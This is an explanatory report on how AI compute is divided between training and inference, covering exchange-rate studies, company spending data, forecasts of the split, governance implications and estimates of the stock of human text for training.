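Ruiloba Portilla compared models' training compute with the number of tokens they used on several tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to reach the same performance, in line with the 2023 estimates.

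The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude, but they measure tokens, not FLOP. If the models with less training compute were also about a third the size, as compute-optimal training would imply, each of their tokens took about a third as many FLOP, and the difference in inference compute would be about 0.66 orders of magnitude. The three exchange rates put the cheapest training share at 58%, 54% and 40%. The comparison also includes models released at different times, so better training methods may account for some of the advantage of the larger runs.

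The exchange rate also depended on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On a scientific coding test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On a test of agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. Extra tokens eventually stopped helping in every period studied.

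*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer should train a model when it knows that users will sample the model repeatedly. The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford, used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from earlier work and trained 21 heavily overtrained ones themselves.

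Roberts and colleagues' Train-to-Test scaling laws use one budget for training and another for inference. A smaller model can be trained on more text within the training budget and make more attempts within the inference budget. In one setting, a 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts with the compute that a 901-million-parameter model needed for about one. They then asked which model was most likely to produce at least one correct answer.

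They predicted this in two ways. One adds a term to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so that error also falls with the number of attempts. The other estimates how success rates vary between questions, because repeated attempts don't help with a question the model can never answer. A model that always gets half the questions right and always fails the other half has an average success rate of 50% however often it tries. The two methods predicted the results of the new overtrained models with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%.

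Both methods favoured small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. These overtrained models also did better in practice on all eight tasks. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best model trained in the usual proportions, which had 455 million parameters. By the 6-FLOP rule, the smaller model had about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one about 20. Overtrained models still did better after further training on particular tasks. On one set of science questions, they scored 56.1% against 29.0% with one method of further training, and 66.8% against 57.6% with another.

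These results are strong evidence that repeated sampling makes overtraining more worthwhile, but they come from small models on simple tasks, and some scores were very low. On one set of school science questions, even the best model succeeded only 0.14% of the time before further training. The scoring also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, while a real user would need a way to find the correct one. Roberts and colleagues fixed the two budgets separately, so their laws show how to use each budget but not how to divide compute between them.

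The trade-off may be less favourable for reinforcement learning. Toby Ord estimates in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that increasing this training 10,000-fold improves performance as much as increasing inference 100-fold. The cheapest split would then give reinforcement learning a third of the compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

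### Train once, deploy many

A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. *GATE* therefore treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a cost that the company pays with every use. An employer, by contrast, has to train each human worker separately. Epoch AI argues that this difference gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

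The argument has two premises. First, doubling the inference compute for a given model doubles the number of copies that can run, and so doubles the output. Second, a company that trains a model with x times less compute can keep output the same by using x^c times more inference compute, where c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Together, these premises imply that output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute.

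Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ for inference, and c is 1. Doubling inference alone would double its output. Doubling training alone would too, because the better model would do twice as much with the same inference. Doubling both would give it four times the output from twice the compute. If c were 0.5, doubling both would give it 2.8 times the output.

The trade-off works only over a limited range, but that alone doesn't refute the argument. A company that increases training and inference compute in proportion never has to replace nearly all of one with the other. For any particular task, though, the gains must end at some point. Producing a token takes at least about one operation, for instance, so training can't keep reducing the compute per token forever.

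The first premise also fails if customers don't want twice as much of the same work, or if a job can't be divided among more copies. Epoch AI's calculation holds prices constant, although extra output might lower them. In a deliberately simple model of an economy where AI makes the chips it runs on, Epoch AI finds that growth keeps accelerating, because each doubling of the chips also leads to better-trained AI. The model ignores wear on the chips and assumes all output goes into making more of them.

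### Testing the assumptions

Epoch AI's derivation of the cheapest split assumes that the company knows in advance how much its customers will use the model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years before it knows this. A company that plans an even split and then gets four times the expected demand will use 80% of its compute for inference, if it can find the chips. It can't change how it trained that model, but it can overtrain the next one.

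If chips are scarce, the company's total compute is fixed and customers will take all the output it can supply. Anthropic has been in this position. The company can then choose the split that maximizes output without knowing total demand. The output formula above, I × T^c, is largest when training takes c/(1+c) of the total compute. Since c is α/β, this is the same share as before.

Demand also depends on how good the model is. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company without competitors that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. Each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their purposes, so a better model attracts more customers and can sell at a higher price. If the company makes both the model and its training text 1% larger, its training cost rises by 2% and its inference cost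 by 1%. It should keep increasing both as long as the extra revenue covers the extra cost. The best split therefore depends on how much customers will pay for quality, as well as on the technical exchange rate.

Hao and Merrill found that current spending on training is too high to maximise profit if customers value each doubling of quality equally. In their model, the spending trend makes sense only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. However, they assume for simplicity that extra text is useless unless the model also grows. This rules out overtraining, which Roberts and colleagues found very useful, so Hao and Merrill can't show how demand for quality would affect a company that can overtrain.

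The derivation also depends on the trade-off holding at the margin, meaning for small changes from the company's current split. If the conclusion is wrong, Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is that this condition fails. A company might have used every known way to reduce inference compute and still have a huge inference bill. It would then spend mostly on inference, because more training would no longer reduce that bill.

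Training can also change the exchange rate between training and inference. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simple mathematical model in which more training makes error fall faster with each additional attempt. A constant exchange rate leaves out this benefit, which moves the best split towards training until the effect levels off.

Different prices for training and inference complicate the result less, because the same derivation works in dollars. If the exchange is one for one and a FLOP of inference costs twice as much as a FLOP of training, the company should still spend equal amounts on each, but it will get twice as many FLOP of training as of inference. Inference could cost more per FLOP because it depends more on memory speed, or less because it happens after training, when chips are cheaper.

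If each of a company's models uses its own best split and they all face the same exchange rate, the company's totals follow the rule too. But a model that customers abandon after six months has less inference to justify its training than one they use for years, and an unreleased model has none from customers. When a company distills a large model into smaller ones, it should compare the cost of training the large model with the savings across all the small ones.

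### Comparing the prediction with actual spending

Epoch AI originally compared a year of inference with one training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as running them on 30 trillion. The two amounts of compute were close, as the rule predicts.

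Spending data allow a better test, but the result depends on whether "training" means all research compute or only final training runs. The table shows each one's share of spending if inference for users were the only other expense. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs for OpenAI in 2024 and for MiniMax and Z.ai. The other two rows assume that final runs took 10% of research compute.

| Company and period | All research compute, as a share of research plus inference | Final runs, as a share of final runs plus inference |
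|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 22% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 9% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 66–73% | 16–21% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 46% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 95% | 70% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the better test, because the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai combine slightly different accounting periods and both companies had few customers. When all research counts as training, training's share of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic ranges from 50% to 74%. This fits the prediction of roughly equal spending, although most of the shares are on the high side. When only final runs count as training, OpenAI spent about four times as much on inference as on training in 2024 and ten times as much in 2025.

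The right comparison depends on why companies run experiments. If a larger final run needs proportionally more experiments, making it 1% larger raises total research compute by 1%, and the rule applies to all research compute. If the experiments need the same compute regardless of the final run's size, the rule applies only to the final run. Denain and Wu's estimates somewhat support the first possibility, because final runs took a fairly similar share of research compute at three companies of very different sizes. But three companies are too few to establish this, and some experiments lead to methods that reduce the compute needed to train and run every later model.

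Counting all research compute as training overstates the training share, because a lot of that compute is inference. But if only final runs should be counted, and a 1% saving in inference still took 1% more training, OpenAI could have cut the combined cost of final runs and inference in 2025 by about 40% by training more heavily. A company short of chips would be unlikely to pass up such a large saving. The trade-off may have become much less favourable by then. For OpenAI's 2025 spending to be optimal, a 1% saving in inference would have to take 10% more training, which is well outside the range that Villalobos and Atkinson counted as efficient. For the 2024 spending to be optimal, it would have to take only about 3.6% more, which is within that range.

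OpenAI may also have planned for much less demand than it got, since its inference spending rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025. If final training runs took up 10% of its spending on research compute in 2025, they cost about $0.8 billion, which is much closer to its inference spending in 2024 than in 2025.

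## Forecasts of how the split will change

Forecasters can find recent trends in either direction. The share of compute spending that Anthropic uses to serve paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year, while OpenAI's inference share roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

The consultancy Deloitte (2025) expects inference to take most AI compute, and Yang Yuanqing, chief executive of the computer maker Lenovo, expects the same (GMT8 Press, *Lenovo's CEO Yang Yuanqing*, 2026). McKinsey's *The future AI workload* projects fast growth in inference up to 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast, both put the split between training and inference at large AI developers as roughly even. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects research to take most of the leading company's compute.

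| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, November 2025 | All AI compute | 50% in 2025, 67% in 2026 |
| Yang, February 2026 | Demand for AI computing | 30% now, at least 80% in future |
| McKinsey | Data-centre power, including non-AI uses | Over 40% in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Large AI developers | Similar to training |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A simplified AI company | About 50% |
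| Dean, April 2025 | The leading AI company, customers only | 30% in 2025, 13% in late 2027 |

### The case that inference will dominate

Deloitte argued that the compute used for inference grows with use, while the compute needed to train a model doesn't. Summarising one document takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but billions of people and businesses make such requests, and they make them more often each year. Deloitte added that a model that reasons at length can use over 100 times as much compute as one that answers directly. It also thought that demand for training compute was growing more slowly than in 2023 and 2024, because training text was running short and larger models were bringing smaller gains.

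Deloitte gives little evidence for its numbers. It cites one article for the whole series (a third in 2023, half in 2025, two thirds in 2026), the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025). The article's author is the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the makers of chips designed for inference. He wrote that training outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, and that an "emerging consensus" expected the two to be equal in 2025 and inference to exceed training after that. He gave no measurements and no figure for 2026, so the two thirds seems to be Deloitte's extrapolation.

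Yang's figures conflict with Deloitte's. In February 2026 he put the current ratio of training to inference at 7 to 3, which makes inference 30% of demand, while Deloitte put it at 67% for that year. He expected the ratio to reach at least 2 to 8 but gave no date. GMT8 Press' *Lenovo Chairman Yang Yuanqing* (2025) quotes him saying that AI computing is moving from training in public clouds to inference in local data centres and on devices. Yang has a commercial interest in this shift, because it would help sales of the equipment Lenovo makes.

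McKinsey's projections imply that inference will grow from about 45% of AI power in 2025 to 56% in 2030, a much slower shift than Deloitte's or Yang's. McKinsey's own figure for 2030 is 40%, which is lower because it is a share of all data-centre power. McKinsey projects that total demand will grow from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 in 2030, of which about 63 will be for work other than AI. Inference would therefore use about 88 of the remaining 156 gigawatts. The 2025 share comes from the same calculation, using McKinsey's projection that inference will grow by 35% a year.

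Nobody has published a measurement of the worldwide split that could show whether Deloitte's forecast for 2026 was right. OpenAI's even split in 2025 matches Deloitte's figure for that year. Anthropic's 27–34% in the first half of 2026 is about half of what Deloitte forecast, but the forecast covers all AI compute, most of which belongs to other companies.

### World totals and company totals

The five frontier labs that Epoch AI tracks together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres take time to install them. The labs used 38% of the roughly 16 million that were running if installation takes one quarter, or 51% of roughly 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI concludes that the share was probably under half. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may add as much as 5%.

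Some of the other chips run the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for billions of people. Others run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or train and run models for images, biology and robotics. Much of this work is probably inference. The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it once, and its users then pay for all the inference.

Deloitte's figure of two thirds could therefore be right even if the frontier labs use a much smaller share of their compute for inference. Suppose the labs have 40% of the world's AI compute and use half of it for inference. Everyone else would need to use 78% of their compute for inference to bring the world total to two thirds. If the labs used a third for inference, as Anthropic did in early 2026, everyone else would need to use 89%.

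The labs' share is also growing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. He includes chips that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models. New chips do several times as much computing per watt as old ones, so he expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if the trend continues.

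This growth could change the worldwide split without any company changing its own. If the labs use 50% of their compute for inference and everyone else uses 80%, inference takes 68% of the total when the labs have 40% of the chips, but 59% when they have 70%.

Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Dylan Patel thinks prices could also limit the two companies' growth. Other buyers can already make money from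 chips at today's rates of $10–15 million a year per megawatt, so OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay $25–50 million to outbid them.

### The case for parity

*AI in 2030* projects that training and inference compute will each grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030. It argues that the two should stay close because, under the trade-off described earlier, a very uneven split wastes compute. This "parity" is only approximate, since Epoch AI found that large developers had reported putting 60–80% of their spending or energy into inference.

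Epoch AI considers two ways the balance between training and inference could end. Developers might run out of ways to trade compute between the two, or they might struggle to find enough electricity in one place for a large training run, while they could still spread inference over many smaller sites. Epoch AI sees no sign of the first and expects power supplies to be adequate until 2030.

The projected growth rate is harder to sustain than the split between training and inference. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while it lasts, and that the installed total grows 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and runs stayed the same length, a single run would need over a third of the world's chips after four years, and inference growing at the same rate would need chips too. The projection for 2030 therefore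 depends on the frontier labs taking most of the world's supply, or on supply growing faster, as in 2025, when it roughly tripled.

Amodei reached a similar split by a different argument, based on diminishing returns. A company that raises training's share of its compute from 50% to 70% has only 1.4 times as much compute for training. Because capability improves with the logarithm of compute, its models would improve only slightly, and the company might gain more from serving customers or hiring engineers. But a company that trained nothing would soon have an outdated model and no customers. He concluded that training should take a substantial fraction of compute, "not 5%, not 95%", and used 50% as a round number, not as Anthropic's target.

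The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that if more research does speed up progress, a company should want to put more than half its compute into it and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that returns diminish once a company is spending $50 billion a year on training. They disagree about how much a slightly better model is worth. The logarithm describes how capability grows with compute, but a small lead in capability could bring in a lot of revenue or make the next round of research much faster.

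### The case that research will take more

Dean's projections accompany AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean projects the following split of the leading company's compute, in per cent.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
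| Research experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The main change is that experiments get a rapidly growing share of compute. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company has plenty of research labour but too few chips to test all its ideas. The share used to run the AI researchers stays at 6%, because additional ones would have no chips to experiment with. Customers get a smaller share, partly because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research first. The compute serving customers still grows, from 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027.

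Dean calls this division a best guess and "not an informed forecast", unlike the projections of chip supply, which have held up well so far. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI probably averaged around 900,000. The division has a mixed record. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, far above Dean's 30%, but Dean's 28% for 2026 is within Anthropic's range for the first half of that year. For 2024, Dean also gives training runs ten times as much compute as experiments. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, although Dean's "training runs" may include large models that OpenAI never released.

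The table also shows how research can take most of a company's compute while inference takes most of its operations. Generating data, running AI researchers, serving customers and monitoring are all inference. Together they take 56% of compute in 2024 and 45% in late 2027. By then Dean expects reinforcement learning and other post-training, the stages after pretraining, to make up 95% of training runs, and these stages also involve a lot of inference. Yang and Dean could both be right if Yang was counting every use of a model and Dean only the use by customers.

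According to the summary of the 2026 Dylan Patel interview, labs are shifting compute from inference to research as they get closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of inference, several times what the compute costs, and can spend the difference on training.

### Demand, advance orders and money

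AI companies order most of their capacity before they know how much customers will want. Amodei put the delay at one to two years. He described a simplified company that has ordered $100 billion of compute for a year, plans to use half of it for inference, and earns $3 for every $1 of compute it uses to serve customers. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens if demand differs from the plan.

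| Compute customers want | Left for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 210 | 110 |

In this model, customer demand determines the split, and a company that overestimates its sales and buys too much compute ends up with a high research share and a loss. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, a rate that would have taken it from $10 billion to $1 trillion in two more years. Amodei said that if the company bought $1 trillion of compute expecting that growth and earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) contrasts this caution with the plans of far larger companies, such as Amazon, which planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year.

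A company that orders cautiously will often have more demand than it can serve, which in Amodei's model lowers the research share. But Anthropic's research share rose in the first half of 2026, even though chips were scarce. Its revenue grew much faster than the cost of serving customers, so it could leave some demand unmet and still bring in much more money. The model leaves this out because it holds revenue per dollar of compute constant.

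That ratio also determines how much research a company can pay for without investors. If each dollar of inference compute brings in r dollars, and the company spends all its revenue on compute, research can be at most 1 − 1/r of its compute spending. At Amodei's $3, the limit is 67%. Anthropic brought in about $6.80 per dollar of serving cost in the first half of 2026, for a limit of 85% before salaries and other expenses. A year earlier it brought in $1.14, for a limit of 12%, and investors had to pay for most of its research. Fundraising therefore constrains Anthropic's research share much less than it did then, as long as its margins last.

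Reducing the compute needed for each task can shift the split toward either training or inference. If the compute per task halves, total inference compute falls when customers ask for less than twice as many tasks and rises when they ask for more. The evidence for 2026 points to a rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that software developers see usage limits as a sign of scarcity. When customers are already waiting, a company can sell the capacity it saves or use it for research.

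Longer reasoning increases inference compute more directly than larger training runs do. If a model writes ten times as many tokens for every answer, inference takes about ten times the compute. A compute-optimal training run that uses ten times the compute produces a model that needs only about three times as much compute per token. But reasoning also adds to research compute, through reinforcement learning.

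Safety decisions have recently begun to affect the split too. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks and had yet to release its Astra model, and that Anthropic was holding back a stronger model of its own. Withholding a model raises the research share at first, because the model uses no compute to serve customers. But if rivals catch up with the models on sale, the company earns less per megawatt and can afford less research later. Delaying training may affect the split less. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. If final runs take only about a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, such a delay frees few chips, and the company can use them for experiments as easily as for customers.

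### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI does not attribute the decrease to companies giving up on training in favour of inference.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match a model that would previously have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

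OpenAI could have got a better result by applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models, and OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality problems to train on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Cheaper inference may also have been a reason, but Epoch AI gives it less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

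OpenAI's total research compute kept growing while its final training run shrank. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. A smaller training run is therefore poor evidence that research is getting a smaller share of compute, since the company may have moved the chips to experiments.

Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and each further increase would then require much more total training compute. On this basis, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said the forecast might be wrong mainly because of shortages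 of practice problems and good text.

### What a shift to inference would mean for governance

Many proposals for governing AI assume that the most capable models are those trained with the most compute. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) considers what happens if that stops being true. Ord's answer depends on whether companies use extra inference compute to serve customers or to train better models.

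Suppose developers use the extra inference compute to serve customers. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as increasing pretraining compute by 0.7 of an order of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. It would still fall below the training-compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, which applies its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ FLOP, and in a since-revoked US executive order, which used 10²⁶. Regulators could count inference as well, but they would then be regulating how people use a model, which is harder to check than how a developer trained it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule more complicated.

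Heavier use of inference would also have some benefits. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips that trained a model can run only a hundredth as many copies of it when training ends. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than those workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Stolen or freely published models would be less useful to people who couldn't afford to run them. But richer users could buy better answers, and governments would find it harder to track frontier AI by monitoring the largest data centres.

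The effects are different if companies use the inference to train new models. A model can reason at length about a problem, and the developer can train a new model to give that answer directly, then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and within three days it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated a world champion. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models. If it did, a company could make rapid progress out of public view, because the EU's rules apply only when a company deploys a model. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose the capabilities of their internal models.

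Later evidence on these claims is mixed. GPT-5 illustrates the problem with thresholds, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's measurements, described earlier, imply almost the same exchange rate as Ord's rule, but they show that extra tokens eventually stop helping, which limits how much they can improve a small model. Ord acknowledged such plateaus and expected developers to keep pushing them back.

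*AI in 2030* disputes the premise that inference will grow at the expense of training, because reasoning models also improve with more training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also assumes that training compute will keep growing, and finds that fixed training-compute thresholds would catch a growing number of new models each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a steadier 14–16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a small model that reasons for a long time could still fall below that threshold, which is the problem Ord raised.

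Ord also thought that higher running costs might leave more room for small companies, because having fewer customers to spread training costs over would matter less. So far the industry has become more concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic using their revenue per chip to outbid others for compute. The period when human-level systems cost more than human workers could also be brief, because the cost of reaching a given capability has been falling quickly.

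### Observations that would favour each forecast

Accounts from AI companies can't confirm that inference dominates worldwide while those companies have under half of the chips. Cloud providers could supply better evidence by reporting how much of their capacity customers use for training and how much for inference. Chip sales would be less useful as evidence. Deloitte expects companies to buy over $50 billion of inference-optimised chips in 2026, but it also expects most inference to run on the general-purpose chips also used for training. Yang's 80% figure is difficult to test because it has no date.

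Parity predicts that the companies' splits will converge. The share of compute that Anthropic uses for customers should rise towards half as the capacity it has ordered under long contracts arrives, while OpenAI's should stay near half even if its revenue grows quickly. Evidence from periods when chips are less scarce would be most useful, because when a company is turning customers away, its inference use doesn't show how much inference customers would buy.

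Dean's forecast is the easiest to test because it predicts that the leading company will use 20% of its compute to serve customers in early 2027 and 13% by the end of that year. A falling share would not confirm the forecast by itself, because weak sales would also reduce it. In Amodei's model, however, weak sales also cause losses and leave spare capacity. If a company is deliberately moving chips into research, its serving share should fall while its margins stay high and its customers still face usage limits. Testing the forecast would also require data on the company's internal compute use, to show whether the chips are running experiments, as Dean expects, or mostly running AI systems that write code.

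## How much human text exists and when training will have used it

Developers can keep enlarging their training runs only if they have enough text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a run with ten times the compute needs about three times as much text. People write new text far more slowly than chipmakers add chips.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. That didn't happen. In a revised version of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to around 2028 and estimated the usable supply of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

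The date is when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the whole supply. Developers could still make progress after that by enlarging their models or turning to other kinds of data.

### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They estimated its size from the number of results Google reports for particular words. If a word appears on 0.1% of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

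To convert pages to tokens, Villalobos and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on. Its pages hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combined with the central estimate of the number of pages, these values give 440 trillion tokens. The researchers also let each value vary over its plausible range, which gave a median of 510 trillion.

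The number of web pages is the least reliable input to the estimate. The estimate uses Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Common Crawl may also underrepresent languages other than English, in which case the web could be up to 2.25 times larger than estimated.

| Stock of text, before any adjustment | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% range |
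|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. User statistics from the large platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The researchers scaled this figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years. The total includes social media posts and other text that search engines can't reach, so they treated it as an upper limit for the indexed web. They estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, but left this private text out of the usable supply, mainly for legal and privacy reasons.

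The supply of human text grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because 2–16% of links stop working each year or because Google limits what it lists. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by 0–10% a year. Their forecast doesn't depend much on this rate. After ten years of 20% growth, the web would be 2.4 times larger than after ten years of 10% growth, and training datasets have been growing by that factor every year.

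Developers couldn't fill the gap by hiring writers either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year. That is the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl, and wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Adjusting for quality and repetition

A lot of web text is of little use for training. To estimate how much is worth keeping, Villalobos and colleagues looked at experiments that tested whether discarding the worst text improved the resulting model. In one, the best model was trained on about a tenth of the original crawl, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth. From this and similar results, they judged that developers can use 10–40% of web text after removing duplicates. Epoch AI notes that the makers of FineWeb, a public training dataset, kept about 15%.

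Adjusting for repetition instead raises the estimate of usable text, because a model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text, though each pass adds less than the one before. An earlier experimental study concluded that repetition can make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because a 15-fold gain would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically make.

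At the middle of the quality range, about 20% of the text is usable, which leaves roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens. Training on them more than once makes them worth 300 to 500 trillion, so the headline figure of 300 trillion already includes the gain from repetition.

### The training run this would support

Three steps turn the supply into a training run:

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters.
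2. By the 6-FLOP rule, the run would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴), or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
3. In general, training on D tokens at this ratio takes 0.3 × D² FLOP.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, almost twice as much. They expect the supply to reach about 400 trillion tokens by then, and 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² is 4.8 × 10²⁸. Growth of the web can account for most of the difference. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the indexed web would grow by 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. At that rate, 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 390 trillion in 2028.

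Compute rises with the square of the data, so the tenfold 90% range for the estimated supply, 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, corresponds to a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate of the largest training run that text alone could support was as high as 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP because it counted the entire indexed web and discarded nothing for quality.

The supply of human text also limits how many tokens a model could process with the compute used to train it. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the compute that trained a model on 300 trillion tokens could run it on 900 trillion.

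### When demand would reach the supply

Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways, the first of which extends the past trend. They fitted a line to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and would reach 300 trillion in just under four years at this rate.

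The other projection is based on a forecast of compute for the largest training run in each year, and gives the amount of text that run would need at 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest when the paper was written, needs 13 trillion tokens. This projection follows the past trend until about 2030 and then grows more slowly, because electricity, chip production and money limit how fast compute can grow.

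Giving the two projections equal weight produces a median date of 2028 for training to have used the full supply, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The range is this narrow, even though the supply could be three times larger or smaller than the central estimate, because demand grows so quickly that the supply has little effect on the date. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a supply ten times larger would last only 2.6 years longer.

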